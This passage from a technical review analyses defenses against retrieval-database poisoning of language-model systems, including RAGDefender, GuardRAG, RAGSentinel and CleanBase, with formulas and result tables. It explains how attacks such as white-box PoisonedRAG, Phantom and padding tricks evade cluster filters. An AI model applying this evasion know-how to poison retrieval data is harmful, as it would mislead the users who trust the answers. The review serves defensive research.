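Kim and colleagues ran an ablation, in which researchers remove or replace part of a method to see what it contributes, and found that the method depends heavily on the estimate. With six poisoned passages per benign one on Natural Questions, the full method had an average ASR of 0.05. Replacing the estimate with half the number of retrieved passages raised the average to 0.52, and using the first step alone gave 0.34. Changing p to 1 or 3, or m to 3 or 7, raised the full method's average by no more than 0.03.

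### The multi-hop estimator cannot count a majority

Clustering is less suitable for multi-hop questions, Kim and colleagues argue, because the honest passages cover different parts of the answer and don't form a single group. For these questions, RAGDefender instead looks for passages that are unusually similar to all the others. For each passage i, it calculates the mean and the median of its cosines with the other passages. It counts the passage as poisoned if both of these conditions hold:

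mean(i) > the mean of all the passages' means

median(i) > the median of all the passages' medians.

The median condition limits the estimate because at most half of the values in a set can be strictly above its median. With five passages, the estimate cannot exceed two, even if four are poisoned. In the running example, it is less than two.

| Passage | Mean cosine with the others | Median cosine with the others |
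|---|---|---|
| A (poisoned) | 0.730 | 0.725 |
| B (poisoned) | 0.733 | 0.730 |
| C (poisoned) | 0.728 | 0.725 |
| D (benign) | 0.563 | 0.550 |
| E (benign) | 0.563 | 0.550 |
| Value to exceed | 0.663 | 0.725 |

All three poisoned passages exceed the overall mean, but only B also exceeds the overall median, so the filter estimates that one passage is poisoned. It selects a single pair, A and B, which get equal scores, and removes one of them. Two poisoned and two benign passages reach the language model.

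The published results don't show the failure the formula predicts. Kim and colleagues tested several ratios of poisoned to benign passages. The table gives the ASR with RAGDefender and the Contriever retriever, averaged over six language models. HotpotQA is the multi-hop set.

| Poisoned passages per benign one | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
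| 2 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Each HotpotQA question comes with two honest passages, so at the highest ratio in the table there are twelve poisoned passages and two honest ones. The printed formula could count at most seven of the fourteen as poisoned, which would leave at least five poisoned passages. At this ratio, the ASR was only 0.11 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.52 in the Natural Questions ablation that fixed the estimate at half. The difference in question sets alone is unlikely to explain this gap. The ASR on HotpotQA was also lower at every ratio above one than at a ratio of one, the only ratio in the table at which the formula could count every poisoned passage.

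The setup is ambiguous because the paper also gives the number of retrieved passages for HotpotQA as two. If the filter received only two passages, each would have only the cosine it shares with the other. Neither could then exceed the mean, so the estimate would always be zero and the filter would remove nothing. The reported results also don't fit that reading.

The experiments therefore probably used a different calculation from the printed one. The program may simply not have applied the median condition as written. The mean condition alone gives the correct estimate of three in the example, because a few low values can pull the mean below most of the others. Whatever the explanation, the HotpotQA results are evidence for the program that produced them rather than for the published formula.

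It is also unclear how a deployed system should choose between the estimators. The paper bases the choice on the type of question, but in the capital-of-France example it justifies the choice by a gap in the passages' similarity to the question. SecAI-Lab's software package for RAGDefender has the user specify whether a task is single-hop or multi-hop. A system that receives both types would need to distinguish them before filtering.

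### RAGDefender's results and cost

In the paper's headline result, RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate from 0.89 to 0.02 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on Natural Questions, with four poisoned passages per benign one. The paper's comparison of retrievers puts the reduced rate slightly higher, at 0.03 to 0.04, in what appears to be the same setting.

Two other defenses did worse in this test. RobustRAG, which has the language model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, had an ASR of 0.69. It relies on honest answers outnumbering false ones, so it has difficulty when most passages are poisoned. Discern-and-Answer, which trains a model to detect conflicts between passages, had an ASR of 0.24.

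RAGDefender worked against other attacks too. With GPT-4o at the same ratio, the attack success rate was 0.03 for PoisonedRAG, for an attack that introduces typographical errors, and for one that uses misleading text written by a language model. Accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.75. A later section covers Kim and colleagues' tests with attackers who vary their texts to avoid the filter.

However, the test conditions favor a cluster filter. Each Natural Questions or MS MARCO question has one passage that contains the answer and several that are only loosely related. On MS MARCO, the poisoned passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.976 with each other, while the benign passages averaged only 0.309. Kim and colleagues present this as support for the method, but the low benign average also means that the benign passages were very different from one another. Benign passages that answer the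 question directly, like those in the Macungie case, are harder to separate from poisoned ones.

One example is a question about which county Berne, New York, is in. The honest passage advertises land for sale in Berne, Albany County. The poisoned passage says that, contrary to a common misconception, Berne is in Saratoga County, not Albany County. Both passages therefore mention Berne and Albany County, and RAGDefender did not remove the poisoned one. Kim and colleagues put such misses at 3%.

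RAGDefender's protection also varied across the three RAG designs in which it was tested. These tests used the LLaMA-7B language model and six poisoned passages per benign one. The table gives averages over the three question sets.

| RAG design | ASR, no defense | ASR with RAGDefender | Accuracy with RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlendedRAG | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| REPLUG | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
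| SELF-RAG | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

BlendedRAG combines embedding search with keyword search. On MS MARCO, adding RAGDefender to it lowered the ASR only from 0.87 to 0.78. The basic system with the same language model and the same ratio had an ASR of 0.12 on that question set. Kim and colleagues still describe the protection as effective and don't explain the difference, so it is unclear whether the search method, the ranking or some other part of BlendedRAG is responsible. A low ASR in one pipeline therefore may not hold in another.

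Very large attacks also get past the filter. With 100 poisoned passages per benign one, the attack success rate for LLaMA-7B on HotpotQA reached 0.82. The paper argues that ordinary monitoring would be more likely to detect an attack of that size. It also acknowledges that performance may be inconsistent when the system retrieves more than about ten passages.

RAGDefender needs little computation. It took an average of 0.77 seconds per question on an ordinary processor, without a graphics processor (GPU). The time was about the same whichever language model was used, as expected for a filter that runs before the model does. RobustRAG took an average of 9.6 seconds and needed between 15 and 34 gigabytes of GPU memory for the open models. Discern-and-Answer took 1.2 seconds, but needed 42 gigabytes for training and about 5 gigabytes to run.

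TrustRAG's clustering stage also adds little time. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, run on much more powerful hardware, it increased the time for 100 Natural Questions queries from 9.2 to 12.6 seconds, or about 0.03 seconds more per query.

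## How can a filter set its distance threshold separately for each query?

A filter can compute its threshold from each query's search results. GuardRAG, by Jiao and colleagues, measures how far each retrieved passage lies from its nearest neighbor, looks for a jump between the small distances and the large ones, and puts the threshold in the middle of the jump. In their tests, this method removed more poisoned passages than any of three fixed thresholds, and it removed fewer benign passages than the loosest of the three.

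### Why one threshold does not suit every query

The comparison used five poisoned passages per question. The attack was presumably black-box PoisonedRAG, because the adaptive figures match those for that attack. Each cell gives the poison removal rate, then the false removal rate.

| Distance threshold | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 54% / 0% | 48% / 0% | 18% / 7% |
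| 0.5 | 67% / 2% | 64% / 0% | 63% / 11% |
| 0.6 | 89% / 12% | 85% / 8% | 83% / 24% |
| Set for each query | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 95% / 10% |

On MS MARCO, none of the fixed thresholds works well. A threshold of 0.4 misses most poisoned passages. At 0.6, the filter catches most of them, but if the results contain five poisoned and five benign passages, it leaves almost one poisoned passage and removes more than one benign passage on average. Jiao and colleagues did not test fixed thresholds above 0.6, but a higher one would probably not help, because the false removal rate at 0.6 is already above the adaptive threshold's on all three question sets.

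On HotpotQA, a threshold of 0.5 missed a third of the black-box poisoned passages, even though they are only 0.347 apart on average. The distance between poisoned passages must therefore vary a lot from question to question, which the averages in the previous sections don't show.

A fixed threshold can also stop working when attackers write their texts differently. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, trained a detector that scores each passage, then padded poisoned medical passages to the length of clean ones with shuffled, meaningless text. The detector still ranked a poisoned passage as more suspicious than a clean one about 95% of the time, but at its original threshold it missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages. With a new threshold that allowed 5% false removals, it missed 32.1%, so most of the failure came from the threshold rather than the scores. TrustRAG's clustering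 stage, which uses fixed similarity thresholds, missed no poisoned passages before the same padding and 82.7% after it.

### Finding the gap

GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of the standard system's five, to bring in more honest evidence. If two passages have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, it keeps only the higher-ranked one. This also protects the next step, because two copies of one text would have a nearest-neighbor distance close to zero and could create a large gap by themselves.

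The filter then computes new vectors with its own encoder and scales them to length 1. For each passage vector hⱼ, it finds the distance to the nearest other passage:

δⱼ = min ‖hⱼ − hₜ‖, over all t ≠ j.

It sorts these distances from smallest to largest, written δ₍₁₎ ≤ δ₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ δ₍ₙ₎, and finds the position m where the step from δ₍ₘ₎ to δ₍ₘ₊₁₎ is largest. The provisional threshold is the midpoint of that step:

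τ̂ = (δ₍ₘ₎ + δ₍ₘ₊₁₎) / 2.

The question about Kasper Schmeichel's father shows how this works. The sorted distances for its ten passages are

0.319, 0.319, 0.324, 0.338, 0.362, 0.611, 0.612, 0.735, 0.800, 0.951.

The first five values belong to the poisoned passages. The largest gap between consecutive values is 0.248, from 0.362 to 0.611, and its midpoint is 0.486. The next largest gap is 0.151, between the last two values.

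The honest passage with a nearest-neighbor distance of 0.611 must be closest to a poisoned passage. If its nearest neighbor were one of the other four honest passages, that passage's distance would also be 0.611 or less, but all four distances are larger. The gap still separates this passage from the poisoned group because the poisoned passages are much closer to each other.

### When to leave the results alone

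Every set of distances has a largest gap, even when no one has planted a passage. Suppose that, of ten clean passages, nine have nearest-neighbor distances spread between 0.65 and 0.80, and the tenth has a distance of 0.95. The largest gap is between 0.80 and 0.95, so the threshold is 0.875, which is loose enough to put most of the clean passages into one cluster.

GuardRAG therefore sets an upper limit, τ_max:

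τ = τ̂, if τ̂ ≤ τ_max

τ = 0, if τ̂ > τ_max.

A threshold above the limit becomes zero instead of being lowered to the limit. At zero, no passages merge and the filter removes nothing.

To calibrate the limit, Jiao and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of the three question sets, none of which they used in the main tests. For each question, they retrieved ten passages from the clean database and averaged the distances of all 45 pairs. The average over the 300 questions was 0.877, and they multiplied it by 0.8 to make the limit more cautious:

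τ_max = 0.8 × 0.877 ≈ 0.702.

They give no further reason for the factor of 0.8 and report no tests of other values. The limit also depends on the encoder and the database, so an operator who changes either would need to recalibrate it.

The limit may switch the filter off less often than intended. The paper reports an average threshold of 0.675 for searches of a clean database. Final thresholds cannot exceed 0.702, and blocked ones count as zero. If the average refers to final thresholds, the limit switched the filter off in at most about 4% of these searches. In the Macungie case, where the largest gap separated the apartment listing from everything else, the threshold was 0.697, just low enough to pass.

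The rule can also switch the filter off when an attack is obvious. If the largest nearest-neighbor distance among the poisoned passages is 0.45 and the smallest among the benign passages is 0.97, the midpoint is 0.71 and the filter removes nothing. The high removal rates suggest that this seldom happened in the tests. Lowering the threshold to 0.702 in such cases would have kept the filter on.

### Merging passages into clusters

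GuardRAG groups the passages with hierarchical agglomerative clustering, as RAGDefender does, but it stops merging once the two closest groups are further apart than τ, rather than when two groups remain. The number of clusters therefore depends on the passages, and a passage unlike any other stays in its own cluster.

This requires a definition of the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses the closest pair of passages, one from each group, and complete linkage uses the furthest pair. GuardRAG uses average linkage, the mean distance over all such pairs. Murtagh and Contreras (2011), in *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering*, give a formula that updates this mean after groups i and j merge, without going back to the individual passages:

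d(i ∪ j, k) = (|i| d(i, k) + |j| d(j, k)) / (|i| + |j|),

where |i| is the number of passages in group i. They describe the method as greedy, because each merge is irreversible. A benign passage that joins a poisoned cluster early on therefore cannot leave it later.

In the K-means example, the poisoned passages A, B and C are 0.40 to 0.45 apart, the benign passages D and E are 0.89 apart, and each poisoned passage is 0.95 from each benign one. The five nearest-neighbor distances are 0.40, 0.40, 0.42, 0.89 and 0.89, which give a threshold of 0.66. A and B merge at 0.40. C is 0.447 from A and 0.424 from B, so it joins them at the average, 0.436. The next merge would join D and E at 0.89, which is above the threshold, so clustering stops.

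When the cosine similarity between D and E fell from 0.60 to 0.30, K-means put D in the poisoned group. The same change only raises GuardRAG's threshold to 0.69, and A, B and C still form a cluster without D. K-means failed because it had to divide the poisoned passages and two unrelated ones into just two groups, whereas hierarchical clustering can leave each unrelated passage in its own cluster.

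The threshold comes from nearest-neighbor distances, but the merging rule compares it with average distances, which are usually larger, so a threshold just above 0.362 might have split the poisoned group in the Schmeichel case. The midpoint leaves a margin of 0.124, and all five poisoned passages form one cluster while the other five stay separate.

### Choosing which cluster to remove

Only clusters of at least three passages are eligible for removal. For each eligible cluster C, GuardRAG computes the centroid μ, which is the average of its vectors, and σ, the average distance of its passages from μ. With q as the question's vector, the suspicion score multiplies relevance, size and tightness:

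S = cos(q, μ) × log(|C| + 1) × 1/(σ + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The filter removes the cluster with the highest score and passes everything else to the language model.

As a rough example, suppose one cluster has five poisoned passages, each 0.38 from the others, and another has three benign passages, each 0.60 from the others. Suppose also that both centroids have a cosine of 0.80 with the question. If all n passages in a cluster are the same distance d apart, σ equals d√((n − 1)/(2n)).

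| Cluster | Relevance | Size term | σ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five poisoned passages | 0.80 | 1.79 | 0.240 | 5.96 |
| Three benign passages | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.346 | 3.20 |

The poisoned cluster scores almost twice as high, with tightness contributing slightly more than size. Relevance probably matters least, because the retriever has already chosen every passage for its match with the question.

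The score only ranks clusters and has no minimum, so if only one cluster is eligible, the filter removes it whatever its score. Ten passages can form at most three eligible clusters, and when five poisoned passages cluster together, the other five can form only one more. Whether the filter removes anything therefore depends mainly on the distance threshold and the minimum cluster size, and several legitimate paraphrases of one fact can also satisfy both.

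### Results with five poisoned passages

Jiao and colleagues tested three attacks on 100 questions from each set, with six language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, and two sizes of Llama 2. The ASR and accuracy columns give averages over the six models, with the range of ASR in brackets.

| Attack | Question set | Poison removal rate | False removal rate | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
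| PoisonedRAG, black-box | HotpotQA | 100% | 3% | 4.0% (0–8) | 87.5% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Natural Questions | 100% | 6% | 0.8% (0–3) | 88.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | MS MARCO | 95% | 10% | 8.0% (2–20) | 85.5% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | HotpotQA | 99% | 1% | 6.0% (3–11) | 89.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Natural Questions | 98% | 2% | 5.7% (0–14) | 89.5% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | MS MARCO | 87% | 8% | 16.2% (10–20) | 79.7% |
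| POISONCRAFT | HotpotQA | 99% | 0% | 2.2% (0–7) | 94.7% |
| POISONCRAFT | Natural Questions | 98% | 0% | 4.5% (0–13) | 95.7% |
| POISONCRAFT | MS MARCO | 99% | 1% | 2.7% (0–7) | 94.8% |

GuardRAG performs worst against the white-box attack on MS MARCO, where the poisoned passages are loosely grouped and lie close to benign ones. An attacker who designs passages to evade GuardRAG can lower its removal rate further.

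Some of the remaining ASR does not come from missed passages. On HotpotQA, the filter removed every black-box poisoned passage, but the attacker's answer still appeared in 4% of replies on average. The models must have produced it for other reasons, such as making an ordinary mistake or mentioning both the correct answer and the attacker's. Replies with both answers account for most of GPT-5's 13% ASR against POISONCRAFT on Natural Questions, since its accuracy there was 99%.

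The paper reports results without a defense for only one of these three attacks, black-box PoisonedRAG. With all ten passages and no filter, the ASR for Llama-2-13B was 77% on HotpotQA, 80% on Natural Questions and 87% on MS MARCO. GuardRAG reduced these rates to 6%, 2% and 8%. GPT-4o had lower rates without a defense, at 30%, 40% and 23%, and GuardRAG reduced them to 8%, 0% and 2%. We can't tell how much of the low ASR for the white-box attack and POISONCRAFT is due to the filter, because the paper gives no baseline for them.

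GuardRAG also did better than three other defenses given the same ten passages. With GPT-4o, RobustRAG had an ASR of 30% to 37% across the question sets. ReliabilityRAG, which looks for a set of passages that don't contradict each other, had 37% to 46%. InstructRAG, in which the model explains how the passages support its answer, had 78% to 87%. None of these three is a cluster filter, and Jiao and colleagues did not test TrustRAG's clustering stage or RAGDefender, so their results don't show that an adaptive threshold is better than those methods.

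GuardRAG took 7.7 seconds per query, compared with 12.0 for RobustRAG, 11.3 for ReliabilityRAG and 1.6 for InstructRAG. Nearly all of GuardRAG's time must go to steps such as encoding the passages and generating the answer, because ten passages have only 45 pairwise distances to compute. GuardRAG used the fewest language-model tokens, about 408 per query compared with at least 1,466 for the others, partly because the model reads fewer passages after filtering.

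### What the extra passages contribute

GuardRAG retrieves more passages and also filters them, so an ablation tested the two changes separately. The ablation used HotpotQA, Llama-2-13B and three poisoned passages per question instead of five.

| Passages retrieved | Filter | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 76% | 22% |
| 10 | No | 74% | 26% |
| 5 | Yes | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | Yes | 3% | 86% |

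Retrieving ten passages without filtering them barely helps. Filtering stops the attack, but when it removes three of five passages, the model has only two left to answer from. With filtering, retrieving ten passages instead of five therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 86%.

The experiment tests clustering and removal together. It doesn't test whether the suspicion score works better than removing the largest or tightest cluster, or whether three is the best minimum size.

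### Other ways to form the clusters

Jiao and colleagues also tested three other clustering methods that don't need the number of clusters in advance. Their original method, hierarchical clustering, gave the best balance between the two removal rates.

DBSCAN here treated a passage as a core point if at least three passages, including itself, lay within its search radius. Core points within that radius of each other share a cluster, and any other passage joins if it is within the radius of a single core point. A benign passage can therefore join a poisoned cluster more easily than under average linkage. With a radius of 0.62, the honest Schmeichel passage, at a distance of 0.611, would enter the poisoned cluster through one neighbor. This kind of joining plausibly explains why DBSCAN's false removal rate reached 48% on MS MARCO, where benign passages lie unusually close to poisoned ones.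 Kim and colleagues also got much worse results with DBSCAN than with hierarchical clustering in RAGDefender.

Affinity Propagation selects some passages as exemplars and assigns every other passage to the exemplar that best represents it. *Clustering*, a guide to methods in the scikit-learn software library, explains that the algorithm repeatedly updates two numbers for each pair of passages. One measures how well the second passage would represent the first compared with other candidates, and the other measures how strongly the remaining passages support the second as an exemplar. The algorithm sets no maximum distance between a passage and its exemplar, so it can assign a benign passage to a poisoned exemplar because the other exemplars are even further away. This may explain why the method removed many benign passages.

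Mean Shift finds regions where passages are dense by starting from a candidate center, moving it to the average position of the passages within a set radius, and repeating this until the center settles. It had a lower poison removal rate than hierarchical clustering on all three question sets. Jiao and colleagues estimated the radius separately for each query, but they used a setting that favors small neighborhoods, and this may have split some poisoned groups.

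The differences in results may therefore partly reflect the settings used, because hierarchical clustering had a threshold rule designed for this task, while Affinity Propagation and Mean Shift ran with general-purpose settings. Better tuning of those two methods might narrow the differences.

### A cutoff based on the majority

In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) also compute a cutoff for each query, arguing that the scale of their distances varies with how similar the retrieved passages are in topic. They start from the opposite premise to GuardRAG's, treating the largest group of passages that agree as honest and removing those that deviate from it. This requires fewer than half of the retrieved passages to be poisoned. GuardRAG's main tests can violate that condition, with five poisoned passages among ten.

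The two filters also measure different things. RAGSentinel feeds the question into a separate language model, first alone and then with each passage, and records how the passage changes the model's internal state. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and then gives each passage a distance dᵢ from the consensus. This distance depends partly on the passage's four nearest neighbors when the system retrieves ten passages, so three poisoned passages that agree with each other are too few to make up all four neighbors.

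The cutoff starts from R, the smallest radius that contains at least half of the k retrieved passages, and expands it:

R′ = (1 + 1/(1 + s)) R.

Here, s measures how spread out the distances are relative to their median. The cutoff R′ is close to 2R when the distances are similar and shrinks toward R when they vary widely. The filter discards passages farther away than R′ and keeps the closest k/2 of the rest, rounded up.

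As published, however, the adaptive cutoff does not affect the result. At least k/2 passages lie within R, and R′ is never smaller than R, so the closest k/2 always pass. The last step then selects exactly those passages, whatever the value of R′. With ten retrieved passages, RAGSentinel always keeps five and discards five, even when none is poisoned.

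## Can poisoned clusters be found in the whole database before anyone asks a question?

The filters described so far examine only the five or ten passages retrieved for one question. CleanBase, which Jin and colleagues published in May 2026, looks for clusters among all the stored passages and removes them before the system answers any questions. It found most poisoned passages when the attacker had written them from a shared prompt or template, but missed about a third of those from white-box PoisonedRAG.

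Few defenses work before anyone asks a question. Kumar and Sahaym sort published defenses by when they act, and their offline group has only four entries: duplicate removal, an outlier score and two checks on a passage's source. CleanBase needs only the passages and an encoder, so a database supplier could run it without access to the retriever or the language model.

### From neighbor lists to cliques

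CleanBase treats the database as a graph, a set of points joined by links, in which each passage is a point. It computes an embedding for every passage and links each one to its k most similar passages by cosine similarity, with k set to 10. Two passages are linked if either is among the other's ten most similar, so a passage can have more than ten links.

Nearly every passage has some neighbors that are also neighbors of each other. When Jin and colleagues searched this first graph for groups, they flagged 99.5% of the benign passages in Natural Questions. CleanBase therefore keeps only the strongest links. It samples half of them at random, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities, and deletes every link in the graph whose similarity does not exceed

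τ = μ + zσ,

with z set to 2.5.

CleanBase then searches the remaining links for cliques, which are groups of passages that are all linked to each other, and flags every passage in a clique of three or more. Every passage in a larger clique also belongs to a triangle, a clique of exactly three, so this is equivalent to flagging every passage that belongs to at least one triangle.

In an example with seven passages and k set to 3, an attacker planted A, B, C and D for one question, and E, F and G are honest reports of one event.

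| Links | Cosine similarities |
|---|---|
| Among the poisoned passages | A–B 0.95, A–C 0.93, B–C 0.92, C–D 0.91, B–D 0.88, A–D 0.87 |
| Among the benign passages | E–F 0.94, E–G 0.84, F–G 0.83 |
| Between the two groups | D–E 0.75, D–F 0.74, D–G 0.72 |

The links in the last row exist because D is the third-nearest neighbor of E, F and G, even though D's own three nearest neighbors are A, B and C. Suppose links across the whole database have a mean similarity of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The threshold is then 0.70 + 2.5 × 0.08 = 0.90, and five links remain: A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and E–F. CleanBase flags A, B and C. It misses D, which has only one link left, and keeps E and F because a pair is too small to count as a clique.

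| z | Threshold | Flagged passages |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.90 | A, B, C |
| 2.0 | 0.86 | A, B, C, D |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G |

A setting of 2.0 would be best here, but an operator who doesn't know which passages are poisoned can't know that. In tests on a database of financial texts, a higher z reduced false removals and increased misses, and a higher k did the opposite.

### What the error bounds depend on

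Jin and colleagues derive upper bounds on the false removal rate and on the miss rate, the share of poisoned passages that CleanBase fails to flag. Both rates cover all stored passages, whereas the rates in earlier sections cover only retrieved ones.

Let n be the number of benign passages, t the number of targeted questions and m the number of poisoned passages per question, so that the database holds N = n + mt passages. The bounds depend mainly on two probabilities. The first, p_b, is the chance that two random passages have a similarity above τ when they are not both planted for the same question. The other, p_m, is the same chance for two passages planted for one question. The bound on false removals is

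false removal rate ≤ 1 − (1 − p_b)^(k(k−1)/2) + e^λ(k − 1)λ + C(N − 1, k) p_b^k + O(p_b²),

where λ = mt·p_b, C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the other passages, and O(p_b²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as p_b². The opening part covers a benign passage whose neighbors happen to be linked to each other. The part with λ covers chance links to poisoned passages, and the part with C covers a passage that resembles at least k unrelated ones. The bound therefore rises with p_b, with the number of poisoned passages and with the size of the database.

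The bound on misses, which requires m to be at least 3, is

miss rate ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)⁶ p_m³.

A triangle needs three links, which explains the cube. In the proof, each link also requires both passages to be on each other's neighbor lists, so a triangle has six such conditions. The quantity ε limits the chance that unrelated passages crowd a poisoned one off a list:

ε = exp(−(N − m) KL(α‖p_b)), with α = (k − m + 2)/(N − m).

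KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This step is valid only if p_b is smaller than α. With ten neighbors and five poisoned passages per question, a poisoned passage must therefore resemble fewer than seven unrelated passages on average.

If crowding is negligible, the bound is 27% when p_m is 0.9 and 87.5% when p_m is 0.5. These bounds are pessimistic because the proof uses only one triangle, while each of five poisoned passages could belong to six. If each link had an independent 0.9 probability of existing, a passage would have only a 0.9% chance of belonging to none of the six.

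### Do the assumptions hold?

The choice of 2.5 standard deviations assumes that link similarities follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Only 0.62% of a Gaussian lies that far above its mean, so Jin and colleagues describe the surviving links as outliers with more than 99% confidence. Their evidence is a plot of similarities between random benign passages, which looks roughly Gaussian. But CleanBase sets its threshold from links between nearest neighbors. In Natural Questions, each passage's ten neighbors are the closest of about 2.7 million, so their similarities come from the extreme upper end of the range and need not be Gaussian even if those of random pairs are.

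Even for random pairs of passages, similarity scores are far from Gaussian at the upper end. In one ablation, Jin and colleagues skipped the neighbor lists, set the threshold six standard deviations above the mean similarity of randomly sampled passages, and linked every pair above it. If the scores were Gaussian, about one pair in a billion would pass, or roughly 3,500 of the 3.6 trillion pairs in Natural Questions. The graph had 2.34 billion links, too many to search for cliques. Very similar pairs are this common because real databases contain many passages on the same subject.

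If the distribution can have any shape, the strongest guarantee is that at most 1/(1 + z²) of the links exceed the threshold, which is 13.8% for a z of 2.5. It is therefore safer to treat z as a setting to tune than as a confidence level.

The same confusion affects the bounds, because p_b describes random pairs. Jin and colleagues remark that p_b is below 0.01 if similarities are Gaussian and z is 2.5. Those assumptions give a p_b of 0.0062, at which a passage in Natural Questions would resemble more than 16,000 unrelated passages and the bound on false removals would be far above 100%. The true p_b is probably much smaller, since nearest-neighbor links set a higher threshold than random pairs would. But on this database, the part of the bound that contains C drops below 1 only if p_b is less than about 1.7 in a million. Jin and colleagues don't estimate p_b or compare the bounds with their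 measured rates.

The proofs also treat similarities as independent, but by Schubert's bound, two passages that are both very similar to a third must be fairly similar to each other. Benign passages therefore form triangles much more often than the proofs assume, and the formula can underestimate false removals. If links survived independently at the Gaussian rate of 0.62%, a passage that started with 20 links would be in a triangle less than 0.005% of the time, even if all its neighbors had started out linked to each other, whereas CleanBase flagged 1.8% of the benign passages in Natural Questions.

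Finally, the proofs assume that a link requires both passages to list each other, while the main tests require only one of them to. When Jin and colleagues tested the stricter rule, it lowered the false removal rate from 1.9% to 1.5% but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 13.4%, averaged over all attacks and databases. The bounds show which quantities matter, but they don't guarantee the performance of the version that Jin and colleagues recommend.

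### Tests on six databases and nine attacks

The tests used Natural Questions, HotpotQA and four other databases: FiQA (finance), ArguAna (arguments), SciFact (scientific claims) and FEVER (fact-checking against Wikipedia). Five of the nine attacks plant an explicit instruction to give the false answer. The other four are the two versions of PoisonedRAG, GASLITEing and Phantom. GASLITEing adds computed text to a fixed message so that retrievers rank it highly. Phantom's passages are meant to be retrieved when a question contains a trigger.

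On average over the databases, CleanBase missed at most 2.0% of the passages from any of the five instruction attacks. These attacks are easy for a cluster detector to find because they fill in templates. The simplest attack has only one template, so its passages for a given question appear to be identical, and a check for exact duplicates would find them too.

The table gives results for three harder attacks. The false removal rates are from the tests with black-box PoisonedRAG, but on the largest databases they are nearly the same for every attack.

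| Database | Passages | False removal rate | Missed, black-box PoisonedRAG | Missed, white-box PoisonedRAG | Missed, Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 1.8% | 9.6% | 72.6% | 19.9% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 23.8% | 4.4% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 0.8% | 4.4% | 38.2% | 13.8% |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 26.2% |
| SciFact | 5,183 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
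| FEVER | 5,416,568 | 3.4% | 13.0% | 66.0% | 34.4% |
| Average | | 1.9% | 5.7% | 34.2% | 16.5% |

The false removal rate averages below 2%, but that average counts a database of 5,000 passages the same as one of five million. The three largest databases have rates of 1.8% to 4.0%, which amounts to tens or hundreds of thousands of clean passages wrongly removed.

The 6.0% miss rate on ArguAna may be an error. After CleanBase removed the flagged passages, the retriever returned no black-box poisoned passages on that database, and the stricter linking rule missed none. If the true figure is zero, the average miss rate for the black-box attack falls from 5.7% to 4.7%.

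Two detectors that judge each passage separately did worse on PoisonedRAG. DataSentinel, a language model trained to recognize injected instructions, wrongly flagged only 0.4% of benign passages but missed 98.4% of the black-box poisoned ones, which contain a false story rather than an instruction. Meta's PromptGuard missed 35.6% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 27.9% of the benign ones. Comparing passages with each other can therefore reveal poisoning that these detectors miss when they examine one passage at a time.

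CleanBase's accuracy also depends on the similarity measure. On Natural Questions, it missed 9.6% of black-box passages with cosine similarity, 31.6% with Euclidean distance and 91.4% with the dot product. Euclidean distance and the dot product depend on the vectors' norms, and differences in norm can hide that poisoned passages point in nearly the same direction.

### Why fitting each text separately loosens the cluster

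White-box PoisonedRAG rewords each passage separately, and many different wordings can bring a passage equally close to the question. The passages therefore gain different features as they move closer to the question.

The closeness formula, u·v = c² + (1 − c²)(a·b), shows how poisoned passages can move closer to the question while moving further from each other. Suppose two black-box passages each have a cosine of 0.80 with the question, and the rest of their content is very similar (a·b = 0.85). Their cosine with each other is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.85, or about 0.95. If fitting raises their cosine with the question to 0.85 but lowers a·b to 0.50, their cosine with each other falls to about 0.86. With a threshold of 0.90, CleanBase would delete the link between them.

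GASLITEing also fits passages to questions, yet CleanBase caught every GASLITEing passage in every database. These passages share a fixed opening, which keeps a·b high. Jin and colleagues add that the passages are strongly aligned with the target questions, so c is high too. The test was probably small, though, since every ASR reported for GASLITEing is a multiple of 5%, as one would expect from 20 questions.

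Phantom's passages are more varied, which Jin and colleagues give as the reason for its higher miss rate.

### The effect on answers

Jin and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) by having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each reply matched the attacker's answer, instead of searching for a phrase. The system retrieved five passages per question.

| Database | Black-box ASR, before and after CleanBase | White-box ASR, before and after CleanBase |
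|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 88% → 12% | 91% → 73% |
| HotpotQA | 97% → 6% | 94% → 28% |
| FiQA | 45% → 13% | 52% → 25% |
| ArguAna | 10% → 6% | 14% → 6% |
| SciFact | 48% → 7% | 62% → 15% |
| FEVER | 28% → 6% | 37% → 30% |

For Phantom, the average ASR fell from 40.2% to 11.5%. CleanBase worked best against the black-box attack on HotpotQA. Only 1% of the poisoned passages survived, so most of the remaining 6% ASR probably comes from ordinary mistakes by the language model. CleanBase offers little protection against the white-box attack on Natural Questions. The averages include databases such as ArguAna, where the attack rarely worked even without CleanBase.

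### What the whole-database view gains and loses

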